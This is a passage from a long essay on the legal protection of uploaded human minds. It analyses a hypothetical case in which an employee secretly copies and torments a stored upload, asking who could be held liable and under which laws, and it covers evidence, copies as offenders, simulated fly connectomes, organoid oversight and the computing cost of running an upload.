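An upload would also meet most of the standards that courts have applied to others. Martin derives two of these, the ability to understand a right and the ability to choose to exercise it, from a 1990 US Supreme Court case about a woman on life support. A faithful upload of a competent adult would have both abilities while running but neither while paused. Unconscious patients keep many legal protections, however, and a guardian could act for a paused upload as one does for them.

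The Regulatory Review criticises the new state laws as premature and too categorical, since research on AI minds is still early. It exaggerates when it says the laws close the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal a statute. But repeal takes time, and the first uploads might live for years under a law written for chatbots.

Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that opponents of AI personhood fear a company could blame its AI system for harm and avoid paying. An operator could try this with an upload by making it a company director with no money and letting it take the blame. This risk is a good reason to stop operators from passing on their liabilities, but it doesn't justify letting them torture the upload.

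Copying is a more serious problem. If every copy had all the rights of an adult citizen, someone could create 10,000 voters the night before an election. Martin also warns of an "enforcement gap", in which a digital mind claims rights but escapes the duties that come with them. An upload that could copy itself abroad might ignore a court's judgment, though a captive one would not have that option.

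It is also possible that uploads feel nothing. Granting them personhood could then send someone to prison for deleting a file that was never conscious, and commit public money to defending software. People who accept Searle's or Seth's arguments will think this is a lot to sacrifice to protect something that cannot suffer.

Most of these objections concern giving uploads every right at once. Children cannot vote or make most contracts, yet killing or imprisoning a child is a serious crime. A legislature could similarly protect uploads from torture and captivity, give them a representative in court, and decide later about voting and inheritance. Muzyka warns that uploads with some rights but no personhood might end up like livestock, doing dangerous work until their owners disposed of them by an approved method. A limited status could become permanent if operators profited from it.

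The timing of legal protection also matters. In the television series, activists campaign for everyone's right to be uploaded but largely ignore the rights of those who already have been. Marinotti and Lubin see this as a warning that if cheap uploading came before legal protection, far more people could be deleted for missing a payment.

A legislature could make it a crime to torture an upload without recognising uploads as persons, as New York has done for animals. Even Tennessee could do this, because its law defines the word "person" but does not stop legislators from protecting things that are not persons. But the upload would depend on a prosecutor to act, and could not bring a case itself if the prosecutor refused.

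## Who could be held responsible for the abuse?

Anyone prosecuting the abuse of an upload would first have to decide whom to charge. One person might have been cruel, but a hosting company, a data centre, a software maker and a family might all have helped give that person access to the upload. An invented case makes it easier to see what each could be held responsible for.

Clara died two years ago. A hosting firm in country A stores her upload, paused, under a contract with her brother and daughter. Over a week, an employee named Viktor secretly copies the file to servers he has rented in country B. On Friday evening he starts running the copy at ten times normal speed. He torments it for 60 hours, which for Clara lasts 25 days. On Monday he deletes the copy and the logs. The stored file in country A is unchanged, and nobody there has noticed anything missing.

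| Who | If Clara is a legal person | If she is not |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor | Assault, unlawful imprisonment, perhaps murder, and torture in some countries | Misusing computers and breaking his employment contract |
| The hosting firm | Compensation, and possibly a criminal charge for very bad management | Breach of its contract with the family |
| Its managers | Abuse they ordered, assisted or in some cases ignored | Failing in their duties to the firm |
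| The server owner | Assisting Viktor, if it knew | Very little |
| The software maker | Perhaps selling a defective product | Damage to the family's data, if there is any |
| The relatives | Ignoring signs that she was in danger | Nothing, and they may have a claim themselves |
| Countries A and B | Failing to protect her or to investigate | Very little under human rights law |

### The employee

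Viktor may not have committed torture as international law defines it. The UN *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe pain or suffering on a person for a purpose such as interrogation, punishment, intimidation or discrimination. A public official must also have inflicted it, instigated it, or consented or acquiesced to it. Mental suffering is enough, so Clara would not need a body. But Viktor is not an official, and no official knew what he was doing. If he did it purely for pleasure, his lawyer could also argue that he had none of the required purposes.

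This definition is widely regarded as part of customary international law, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, but countries may adopt broader ones. Irish law stays close to the treaty. In the Irish Statute Book's *Criminal Justice (United Nations Convention Against Torture) Act, 2000* (2000), "public official" includes anyone acting in an official capacity, and Viktor was not. Under French law, anyone who commits torture faces up to 15 years in prison. California also punishes private torturers, and its prosecutors need not prove that the victim felt pain, so a jury might not have to decide whether Clara is conscious. But they do have to prove "great bodily injury", and Clara has no body in the ordinary sense.

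The definition of torture in the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, fits an upload's captor better. It covers severe pain or suffering inflicted on a person "in the custody or under the control of the accused", and does not mention officials. Viktor controlled Clara more completely than any jailer controls a prisoner. But the court can try torture as a crime against humanity only when it forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, carried out under the policy of a state or organisation. What Viktor did alone and in secret over one weekend falls far short of that. A company that tormented thousands of uploads as a matter of policy might meet the conditions, if judges accepted that uploads were civilians.

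Governments are preparing a separate treaty on crimes against humanity, and the draft contains the same words about custody and control. REDRESS's *Proposed Revision to the Definition of Torture under Article 2 (2)(e)* (2026) recommends removing them because customary law has never required custody or control. The change would make no difference to Clara, but it could help an upload whose attacker had hacked its senses without taking over the machine it ran on.

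Ordinary criminal law is more promising. English courts have held that "bodily harm" includes psychiatric injury, reasoning that the body includes the brain and nervous system. A judge who accepted Clara as a person could extend that reasoning to an emulated brain. Viktor also confined her for 25 subjective days without her consent, which would be false imprisonment.

Whether he murdered Clara depends on what kind of legal person she is. If each running instance is a separate person, he killed one. If all her instances together are one person, she is still alive in country A, so he tortured her but killed nobody. A legislature that recognised uploads would need to settle this in advance, because a court is unlikely to convict someone of murder under a law that leaves the number of victims unclear.

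If Clara is not a legal person, prosecutors would have to rely on offences against computers and their owners, which can carry heavy penalties. In 2015 an English court sentenced Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, to eight years for leaking the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. But a judge sentencing Viktor for a similar offence would weigh the breach of trust and the cost to the firm, not the 25 days of torment.

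In the United States, even the charge of unauthorised access might fail. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because his job entitled him to use the database. If Viktor's job allowed him to open stored files, he could make the same argument.

Theft would be hard to prove too. In a 1979 English case, *Oxford v Moss*, a student got an exam paper before the exam, intending to read it and put it back. The court held that he had not stolen the information in it, because information was not property. Viktor took only information and deleted only the copy he had made. If he had wiped the stored file instead, prosecutors could charge him with damaging the firm's data. He would therefore face more legal risk for erasing a paused Clara, who felt nothing,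 than for tormenting one who was awake.

### The firm and its managers

An employer often has to pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even wrongs it has forbidden. English judges ask whether the wrong was closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the warden of a school boarding house had sexually abused boys who lived there. The House of Lords held his employer liable because it had undertaken to care for the boys and had given him that task. But in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons did not have to compensate Skelton's colleagues, because he had leaked their data to pursue a private grudge.

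If Clara was a person in the firm's care, Viktor resembles the warden and the firm should pay, but if she was a file, he resembles Skelton and the firm has a good defence. A claimant could still argue that the firm itself was negligent, for instance by letting one employee export an entire mind over a week without a second person's approval. In Britain, an organisation commits corporate manslaughter if gross failures by its senior management cause a death, though a prosecutor would first have to persuade the court that Clara's deletion was a death.

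The contract gives the family a claim whatever Clara's status. Courts rarely award damages for distress when someone breaks a contract, but they make exceptions for contracts meant to provide peace of mind. American courts have long compensated families for distress when an undertaker botches a burial, and an agreement to look after a dead woman's mind is at least as personal. But a standard-form contract of the kind JURIST describes could limit damages to a few months' fees.

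International law has a doctrine for managers who let their subordinates commit atrocities. Under Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute*, a civilian superior is criminally responsible if three conditions hold:

1. The superior knew of the crimes, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.
2. The crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control.
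3. The superior failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or report them to the authorities.

Suppose one of Viktor's managers ignored an automatic warning about a huge outgoing transfer. The doctrine's first condition would probably not be met, and she would go free, because a large transfer suggests theft or a backup much more clearly than it suggests torture. Her lawyer could add that she had no control over servers Viktor had rented himself. The doctrine would fit better if the torment had happened on the firm's own machines and several uploads had complained about him.

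The doctrine applies only to crimes that the court can try, and Viktor's was not one of them. Under most national laws, managers are criminally responsible for crimes they order or assist, and occasionally for gross negligence. A manager who discovered the abuse on Monday and destroyed the remaining evidence to protect the firm could go to prison for destroying it, even if she had no part in the abuse.

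### The server owner and the software maker

The company that rented Viktor its servers in country B knew only that a customer was using a lot of computing power. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal material it stores for a customer if it has no actual knowledge of the material and acts quickly once it learns of it. Governments also may not impose a general duty to monitor everything customers do. Such rules make sense for photographs and text, which a company can take down after someone reports them, but they suit uploads badly because the victim cannot send a report and the harm is complete by Monday. But if the company had received a credible warning on Saturday and kept the machines running, it would have been knowingly helping Viktor.

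Software makers are further from the abuse, and recent American case law favours them. In the US Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system for the Chinese government, knowing that officials would use it to find and torture believers. They also alleged that Cisco had promised in its marketing materials to support the crackdown. No court had decided whether these allegations were true, because the dispute was about whether the case could go ahead.

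The believers relied on two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. Six justices held that judges could no longer create new claims under it. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows suits against someone who "subjects" another person to torture. Eight justices agreed that this word does not cover people who merely aid the torturer, though someone who orders torture may still be liable. Justice Sotomayor, the only dissenter on the second statute, wrote that the court was "slamming the door completely shut" on American citizens with such claims.

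If the designers of a system allegedly built for persecutors are safe from these claims, a company that sells the same emulation program to hospitals, researchers and Viktor is too. Victims may still have claims under ordinary state law. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) notes that the Falun Gong plaintiffs are now trying to continue on that basis.

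Product liability fits better than complicity because it does not depend on the software maker's intent. New EU rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover medically recognised psychological harm to a person and the loss of private data. A program that let anyone start any stored mind without a key or a second approval might well be defective. Clara could claim for her suffering if a court accepted her as a natural person. Otherwise, her family could claim only for lost data, which would not help them because they have not lost any.

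### The relatives

Clara's brother and daughter signed the contract and paid the bills, but they did not hurt her. If Clara were a legal person, they would be more like her guardians and would not have the power over her that paying customers have over uploads in the series *Upload*. A guardian who leaves someone in a care home after learning that the staff beat residents can be liable for neglect. The relatives could be liable in a similar way if they had heard that the firm's employees played with stored minds and did nothing because moving Clara was expensive. They might also have to justify keeping her paused if she had asked to be awake.

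It is less obvious who should receive compensation for the torment. The Convention against Torture entitles a victim to redress and, if she dies as a result of torture, entitles her dependants to compensation. The Clara who was tormented no longer exists. Her nearest surviving relation is arguably the Clara still in storage, who could then be owed money for an ordeal she did not experience. If the law treated both as one person, the stored Clara would be entitled to the money as the victim. The family should not be able to spend it while keeping her paused.

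### Could either country be responsible?

Human rights treaties bind states, so Clara could not use them directly against Viktor. But a state can break a treaty by failing to protect people from each other, as Germany did in the clinic case. In *A v United Kingdom* (1998), a stepfather repeatedly beat a boy with a garden cane, and a jury acquitted him because English law allowed "reasonable chastisement". The European Court of Human Rights held the United Kingdom responsible because its law had not protected the boy adequately. If country A recognised Clara as a person but had no offence that covered what Viktor did, it could be criticised for the same failure.

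The Convention against Torture requires states to take effective measures to prevent torture and to investigate promptly when there is reasonable ground to believe it has happened. The UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the treaty, explained in its 2008 *General Comment No. 2* how these duties apply to private abusers. In a passage reproduced by IHRDA, an African human rights organisation, the committee says a state is responsible if its officials know, or have reasonable grounds to believe, that private people are committing torture and don't exercise due diligence to prevent, investigate and punish it. The officials may also count as complicit. The committee reasons that inaction gives abusers "de facto permission".

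In 2002 the committee applied this standard to Yugoslavia, finding that police in Danilovgrad, Montenegro, had acquiesced when they stood by while a crowd destroyed a Roma settlement. The authorities in Clara's two countries did not acquiesce in this sense, because they didn't know about the abuse. If former employees had told the police in country B that people were renting servers there to torment uploads, and the police had dismissed them, the committee might well find that B had acquiesced.

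Governments might try to avoid these duties by leaving uploads entirely to private companies. The European Court rejected a similar argument in *Costello-Roberts v United Kingdom* (1993). The headmaster of a private boarding school had hit a seven-year-old boy three times with a rubber-soled gym shoe. The government said it was not responsible for discipline in private schools, but the court held that a state cannot escape its obligations by delegating them to private bodies or individuals. The boy still lost, by five votes to four, because the majority thought the punishment was not severe enough to be degrading.

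That rule applies to tasks that are the state's own responsibility, such as running prisons. Looking after a dead woman's upload for her family is probably not one of them. But if Clara had been serving a prison sentence and country A had paid the firm to hold her, Viktor would meet the treaty definition's official-capacity requirement, which he does not meet as an ordinary employee. The UN committee considers that staff of private detention centres act in an official capacity, according to another passage on IHRDA's site. Country A would also not escape responsibility just because the firm is private.

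### Where did it happen?

Viktor typed his commands in country A, and the computers that produced Clara's suffering were in country B. Each country could reasonably say that the crime happened on its territory. If the act counts as torture under the Convention, a state party must also be able to prosecute its own nationals for it, wherever they committed it, and may choose to claim jurisdiction when the victim is its national. If the law treated Clara as a new person, she might have no nationality and could lose that last protection.

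If Viktor flees to a third country, C, that has joined the Convention, C must extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. This is a form of universal jurisdiction, a country's power to try someone for a crime that has no connection to that country. In 2005 an English court convicted Faryadi Zardad, an Afghan militia leader living in London, of conspiring to torture people in Afghanistan. Zardad hadn't worked for a recognised government, but his faction had controlled its area much as a government would, so he counted as acting in an official capacity, unlike a lone employee of a hosting company.

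For ordinary crimes, countries usually extradite a suspect only if his act is an offence in both places, which could decide whether Viktor is ever tried. If country A protects uploads and country B treats them as property, B may refuse to hand him over and may be slow to send its records. A careful abuser would therefore choose where to put the servers, and perhaps where to live, before he copied anything. An agreement among many countries to criminalize torturing uploads would matter more than a very strict law in one of them.

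### Private prisons and Abu Ghraib

Private prisons are the closest existing parallel to companies holding uploaded minds that cannot leave. American courts have not treated them consistently. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), a prisoner in Tennessee said that guards employed by a private company had injured him with tight restraints. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the guards could not claim the immunity available to government guards. But in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), it refused to let a federal prisoner sue a private company directly under the Constitution. In *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012), it refused a similar claim against employees of a private prison because the prisoner could sue under state law instead.

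An upload might not have the alternative of suing under state law. State injury law generally protects persons, and in Tennessee, software can no longer be one. Federal judges could therefore tell an upload held in a private federal facility there to sue under state law, where it would have no remedy.

The lawsuit over Abu Ghraib shows how difficult it can be to hold a contractor accountable even when the victims are undoubtedly human. CACI, a Virginia company, supplied interrogators to the American-run prison in Iraq. TRT World's *Historic Abu Ghraib verdict a stark reminder* (2024), by a lawyer for the detainees, reports testimony that CACI's interrogators told military police to "soften up" prisoners for questioning. Courts martial sent several soldiers to prison, but CACI's employees avoided punishment. The company denies wrongdoing, according to Common Dreams' *'Correct This Injustice'*.

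Former detainees sued in 2008. Their suit originally included 20 claims, according to Just Security, but the jury considered only two, conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. In November 2024 the jury awarded each of three men $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, a total of $42 million. An appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one in March 2026.

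The verdict no longer stands, because after the *Cisco* ruling the Fourth Circuit withdrew its opinion and ordered the case dismissed in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026). The men had argued that their claims corresponded to piracy, one of three eighteenth-century offences for which the Supreme Court had still allowed suits under the old statute. They said that CACI, like pirates, had pursued profit through cruelty, without authority from any government and beyond the reach of foreign ones. Judge Quattlebaum replied in a separate opinion that piracy was robbery at sea. On 30 November 2026 the men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them.

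The plaintiffs lost the verdict because of the statute they had used. The appeals court did not find that the jury had got the facts wrong. A legislature could avoid this problem for uploads by creating an explicit right to sue private abusers and those who knowingly help them. It would also have to extend that right to abuse on servers abroad. Quattlebaum pointed out that the conspiracy took place outside the United States, and an American Viktor who rented machines overseas would make the same argument. His case would be weaker than CACI's, since he gave every command from home.

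### Proving it without a victim

The three Iraqis survived and could tell a jury what had happened to them. Investigators of torture normally depend on such testimony. The Istanbul Protocol, the UN's manual on documenting torture, explains how doctors and psychologists should interview and examine a person who reports it. They record injuries and symptoms, then judge how well these fit the person's account, on a scale that runs from "not consistent" to "diagnostic". The manual warns that a person without physical marks may still have been tortured.

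Even a perfect examination of the surviving Clara would find no sign of abuse, because Viktor abused a different instance and then erased it. He could also have hidden the abuse by inflicting it on this Clara and then resetting her to an earlier state. Both methods destroy evidence, as a murderer does by destroying a body, but they also leave a healthy person who can honestly say that she remembers no crime.

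If a tormented instance survived, investigators might learn more from it than a doctor can from a patient. They could compare its current state with an earlier backup and look for changes that match its story. But an operator who can edit memories could remove the evidence or replace it with something harmless. Someone with a grudge against an innocent host could also create an upload with false memories of being tortured by that host. The upload's distress would be real, and it would pass any test of sincerity.

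Investigators would therefore have to look for evidence outside the upload. Viktor deleted his own logs, but Clara's file is so large that network companies would probably have records of its transfer between the two countries, and the server owner would have bills. Viktor might also have boasted to somebody or kept a recording. English courts have relied on this kind of circumstantial evidence to convict murderers without a body since at least the 1950s.

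These records could show that Viktor ran Clara for 60 hours, but not what he did to her. He might say he was curious and gave her a pleasant garden. If police recovered the list of inputs he sent her, they could work out that he had sent the signals of a burned hand. Proving how she reacted would be harder, and his lawyer would call experts to say she felt nothing.

A court could in principle find out how Clara reacted by running the stored file with the same inputs. If the emulation is deterministic, the same starting state and inputs would reproduce the first run exactly. But this would torture another Clara for 25 days, so no court should permit it. Judges should accept the recovered inputs and evidence about what such signals do to people as enough to show that she suffered, just as they can accept that a burn victim was in pain without repeating the burn.

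The Convention against Torture requires its parties to share all the evidence they have in torture cases, but a formal request to another country can take months, and companies routinely overwrite old records. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, one country can ask another to order a company to preserve data while the request goes through. This would help only if someone suspected Viktor before the records were overwritten.

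### Should the operator have to prove its innocence?

It may seem fair to make the operator explain what happened, because the operator controls nearly all the evidence. The European Court of Human Rights already requires something similar of governments. If police take a healthy person into custody and he comes out injured, the state has to give a convincing explanation. In *Salman v Turkey* (2000), the court applied this rule to a death in police custody because the authorities alone knew most of what had happened. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had taken a similar approach in 1988 to the disappearance of Ángel Manfredo Velásquez Rodríguez, a Honduran student, accepting circumstantial evidence because those responsible for disappearances try to destroy all trace of what they did.

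These cases concern the responsibility of states, which cannot be imprisoned. A criminal defendant is presumed innocent, and convicting people because their records are missing would punish many innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 100,000 hosts abuse uploads and destroy their logs, while 1% of the honest hosts lose theirs each year through faults and accidents. About 1,010 hosts would then have missing logs, and a court that treated this as proof of abuse would be wrong about roughly 1,000 of them, or about 99%.

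The rule could have other bad effects. Honest hosts would want to record everything their uploads thought and did in order to defend themselves, and the uploads would lose what privacy they had. Small hosts might close because the risk was too great, leaving more uploads dependent on a few large hosts. A hacker could ruin an innocent host by wiping its records.

It would be safer to shift the burden of proof only in civil cases, and only where other evidence already points to abuse. If network records showed that Clara's file had left the building, the firm would have to explain why or pay compensation. Losing the records would not make anyone guilty of torture, but deliberately destroying them could be a separate crime, as destroying evidence already is in most countries. A court could then convict Viktor of that crime without having to guess what he did over the weekend. This works only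 if the law requires hosts to keep records.

### When the abuser is a copy

Viktor might himself be an upload. Suppose he copies himself on Thursday, and on Friday one of the two torments Clara while the other goes to work. Both have the same passwords, the same writing style and the same memories up to Thursday, so investigators could prove that one of them did it without knowing which.

If one of several copies of an uploaded mind abused someone, investigators might be unable to tell which copy did it. German police had a similar problem with identical twins in 2009, after thieves stole jewellery worth millions of euros from KaDeWe, a department store in Berlin. DNA from a glove matched two brothers, but the police could not tell which of them had left it, and both went free. Copies would be harder to deal with than twins, since they could add suspects at any time by copying themselves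 again.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of a digital mind might share responsibility for what one of them does. They compare this to holding a person responsible today for what she did last year, since the instances may resemble each other more than she resembles her younger self. This is reasonable for debts. If ten copies do business under one name and one of them injures somebody, the group could pay compensation from its shared funds, as a partnership does.

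It is much less convincing as a reason to imprison them all. My younger self caused who I am now, but a copy that went to work on Friday did not cause the torment and could not have changed it. As with a murderer's backup, guilt should depend on what happened before the two separated. If Viktor planned the abuse on Thursday and copied himself to get an alibi, both instances took part in the plan and should answer for it. If one of them first thought of it on Friday, the other is innocent. If both inherited the plan but one warned the police, he should be able to claim withdrawal as a defense, as accomplices sometimes can.

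An abuser could also torment copies of himself and claim that it was nobody else's business. This defence should fail once the copies have separated, because the copy in pain cannot stop the abuser. Even if the copy had agreed beforehand, that would not help the abuser much, since English law does not let adults consent to serious injury for pleasure.

Some abusive copies might be victims too. An operator could threaten a copy with torture unless it tortured others, or edit it until it enjoyed doing so. The Convention against Torture does not accept a superior's orders as a justification, but many legal systems allow a defence of duress for people who acted under threat, though usually not for murder. Editing is harder to judge. In *R v Kingston* (1994), a blackmailer had secretly drugged a man with paedophile inclinations, who then abused a boy. The House of Lords held that the man was guilty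 because he had intended the abuse, even though he was drugged.

A court that followed *Kingston* would convict an upload of abuse even if an operator had installed its cruelty the day before. That seems wrong, because Kingston's desires were his own and the drug only weakened his resistance to them, whereas the operator created the upload's desires. The operator is more like an adult who sends a young child to steal. The law treats the adult as the thief and the child as his instrument. The operator should therefore be guilty of everything the upload did, although the upload might still have to be kept away from other uploads.

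Age could also become a defence for copies. The International Criminal Court cannot try anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime. If a copy counts as a new person when it first runs, the court could not try a copy of a 50-year-old for crimes it committed in its first 18 years. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to count the years the copy remembers living.

Punishment might not deter a copy. Bostrom and Shulman point out that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group would not fear personal sanctions, so the law might have to act against the group's goals or against whoever created those minds. Suppose an upload named Viktor makes a copy of himself, has it torment Clara, and relies on it to delete itself afterwards. The only instance that had touched her would be gone, but prosecutors could still charge the Viktor who made it if they could show that he knew what it would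 do.

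## Can abuse be prevented or found out where nobody is watching?

A court can punish an abuser like Viktor only after the harm, and only if somebody suspects it. Preventing abuse requires either knowing what other people's computers are running or controlling what they can run. Both were difficult in September 2026, when anyone could download the map of a fly's nervous system and use it however they liked.

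### The fly that played *Doom*

Google and Janelia released the male fly's connectome on 3 September. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that by the following Monday engineers were training it to play *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game.

Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Tulsa, built that version. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* explains how it works. The program converts each frame of the game into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the model's light-sensing cells, then translates the activity of other neurons into moving, turning and shooting. When an enemy hits the character, the program sends a "punishment" pulse to two neurons that release dopamine. The pulse changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre. In a living fly, cells like these help it learn to avoid whatever came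 before an electric shock.

Wormuth then gave a simulated fly $100 to trade bitcoin. The program activates 15 reward neurons when the fly makes money and two neurons that respond to unpleasant stimuli when it loses money, according to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra*. Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, connected the same map to *Minecraft*, using the game's food, light and attacks as input.

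Neuroscientists saw no victim in these demonstrations. Mineault wrote that "virtual fly brains are not conscious" and explained that a fly that seemed to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers had put a flexible learning program on top of the connectome, and that program produced the behavior. Arie Matsliah of Princeton similarly said in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) that people replace the missing parts of the fly with non-biological ones.

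These points show that the models are poor copies of a fly. They don't show that the models feel nothing, but they remove the main reason to suspect that they feel anything. "Punishment" is only a name for a change in some connection strengths, and Wormuth warns that he has no evidence that it teaches the model to survive longer. An earlier version of the model failed tests of conditioned learning. A signal with no clear effect on the model's behaviour is very weak evidence of pain.

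Some people were uneasy anyway. One Reddit user said the virtual fly was being tortured, and someone else built a "fly heaven" of flowering meadows and endless fruit trees. Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* accepts that no conscious fly is trapped in the computer, but notes that people sent the virtual fly into battle and punished it for losing when they could have put it in a virtual garden.

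Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, also thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient. He doesn't want the experiments to stop, but he objects to the lack of respect. He asks what people will do with a cat's or a baby's connectome if they don't take a fly's seriously. This argument is more convincing about habits than about flies. A human mind seems a fairly obvious place to draw a line, but people who have spent years playing with simulated brains may be slow to notice when one of them matters.

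No authority had to approve any of this. British and EU animal-research laws cover living vertebrates and cephalopods, so they would not have protected even a real fly. The map's licence requires users only to credit its makers. According to PlayGround.ru, a computer with eight processor cores can run one fly in real time, so a hobbyist needed no laboratory, grant or ethics committee. By late September, Webb could point to a public list of hundreds of demonstrations, and nobody could have recalled the file if it had been dangerous to release.

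### Brain tissue in a dish

Oversight of research on lab-grown human brain tissue has a similar gap, and scientists in that field have done more to fill it. Neural organoids are clusters of human brain cells, usually a few millimetres across, that researchers grow from stem cells to study development and disease. They are becoming more complex, which raises the question of whether one could ever feel anything.

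The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, made nine recommendations in *Neural organoids* (May 2026). Under these, universities and companies would log every organoid project with their own research-governance staff, who would pass a summary to a central record. Researchers would update the entry if they found something unexpected. Scientists, funders and regulators would agree on a definition of sentience and on features that might indicate it. Tissue banks would refuse to supply projects abroad that UK law would not allow.

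The UK's Human Tissue Act 2004 does not cover material grown from human cells outside the body, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found that no existing regulator is clearly responsible for organoids. The Health Research Authority confirmed that the research falls within its remit only if it involves people or their tissue (HRA, 2026). But the council judged a new law premature because organoids are not yet similar enough to brains to require one. At a meeting in July, interested organisations agreed to write the guidance, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026).

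An international group met in November 2025 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA 50 years earlier. The group's conclusions are in the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Report from the 2025 Asilomar Conference* (2026). A shorter version, the Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), came out on the same day as the fly map.

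Collins reports in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* that participants at the meeting broadly felt fixed prohibitions would be a mistake, because the field is changing fast and a ban might delay treatments. They preferred a decentralised international process that would monitor publications for worrying uses, bring scientists and the public together regularly, train university ethics boards and develop a way to report concerns.

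The British plan would catch problems earlier, because researchers would register projects before publishing. The Asilomar plan would cover more countries. Neither includes inspectors or penalties, so both depend on researchers accepting oversight willingly. Relying on willing researchers is reasonable for organoids, which are hard to grow and mostly come from established laboratories, but it would not have reached someone working at home with a simulated fly they had downloaded.

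The tissue banks are the most useful comparison for uploads. Nobody can grow human brain tissue without human cells, so a supplier can stop a project by refusing to provide them. The equivalent for an upload is the laboratory that scans the brain. But once that laboratory has produced a file, anyone who obtains it can copy it without a supplier.

### Who could run an upload?

Governments would have few places to watch if running an upload took a national supercomputer, but billions if a home computer were enough. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain in real time would take 10¹⁸ operations per second for a network of simplified spiking neurons, 10²² for a model that follows the electrical activity along each neuron's branches, and 10²⁵ for one that also includes the cells' metabolism.

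Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Dividing the required operations per second by that figure gives the number of chips needed at peak speed. The last column assumes that the program runs at 1% of peak speed, roughly what the Shenzhen simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons achieved.

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Chips at peak speed | Chips at 1% of peak |
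|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to match the brain's abilities (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 44 |
| Spiking neurons (2008 roadmap) | 10¹⁸ | about 440 | 44,000 |
| Electrical activity along branches (2008 roadmap) | 10²² | 4.4 million | 440 million |
| Metabolism (2008 roadmap) | 10²⁵ | 4.4 billion | 440 billion |

Carlsmith's figure is not an estimate for copying a particular brain, so the low cost in the first row may not apply to an upload. Memory would also add to the cost. At the lowest estimate, one person's brain data would fill 625 terabytes, and a B200 chip has 192 gigabytes of fast memory. Holding the whole upload in fast memory would take about 3,300 chips, however little calculation it needed. At $35,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $115 million.

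The fly model uses eight cores, so an equally crude model with 500,000 times as many neurons would need about four million.

An operator willing to run the upload slowly could manage with much less hardware. Suppose he stores the 625 terabytes on 80 solid-state drives that each read seven gigabytes per second. Neurons fire perhaps once a second on average, so the program might need to read each connection about once for every second of the upload's life. Reading everything once would take about 19 minutes, so the upload would run about 1,100 times slower than a living brain and experience nearly eight hours in a year.

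This is a best case for the operator, since real programs read their drives much less efficiently. But it shows that limiting computing speed would not fully protect an upload, because slow hardware reduces how long an upload could suffer in a year without making each subjective minute less painful.

On the lower estimates, a large company or a government could afford to run an upload at normal speed today, and a wealthy individual might run one slowly. If the upload has to simulate the brain's chemistry in detail, nobody could afford to run one.

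Computing will probably get cheaper before anyone has a human mind to run. If computing per dollar doubled every two and a half years, roughly its recent pace, then in 25 years the current price of three chips would buy as much computing as 3,300 chips provide now. Memory prices have been falling more slowly, so running a mind could take longer to become affordable. Still, the first human mind file might appear around the time a private person could afford to run it.

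### Three operators

A safeguard that works in a hospital may be useless against a criminal, so the table compares three cases: a firm that wants to comply, a firm that wants to deceive its regulator, and a private person whose computer has no network connection.

| Safeguard | Cooperative firm | Hostile firm | Private person offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise inspection | Finds neglect and rogue employees | Finds what the firm cannot hide in time | Happens only if police have a reason to search |
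| Licensing of large computers | Sets the conditions for hosting | Makes a secret site harder to build | Misses small or slow machines |
| Mandatory records | Show who did what | May be false | Nobody keeps them |
| Hardware that proves what it is running | Confirms that the firm uses approved software | Exposes other software, unless the firm breaks the chip or uses a different one | May refuse to open a locked file |
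| Computing on encrypted data | Stops staff from reading or editing an upload | Does the same, unless the firm has the key | Hides the abuse |
| Right to leave or be switched off | Ends hosting that the upload no longer wants | Fails if the firm blocks the request or keeps a copy | Cannot be enforced |
| Independent guardian | Spots problems and speaks for the upload | Works if the guardian controls something the firm needs | Doesn't know that the upload exists |

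### Inspecting a firm that cooperates

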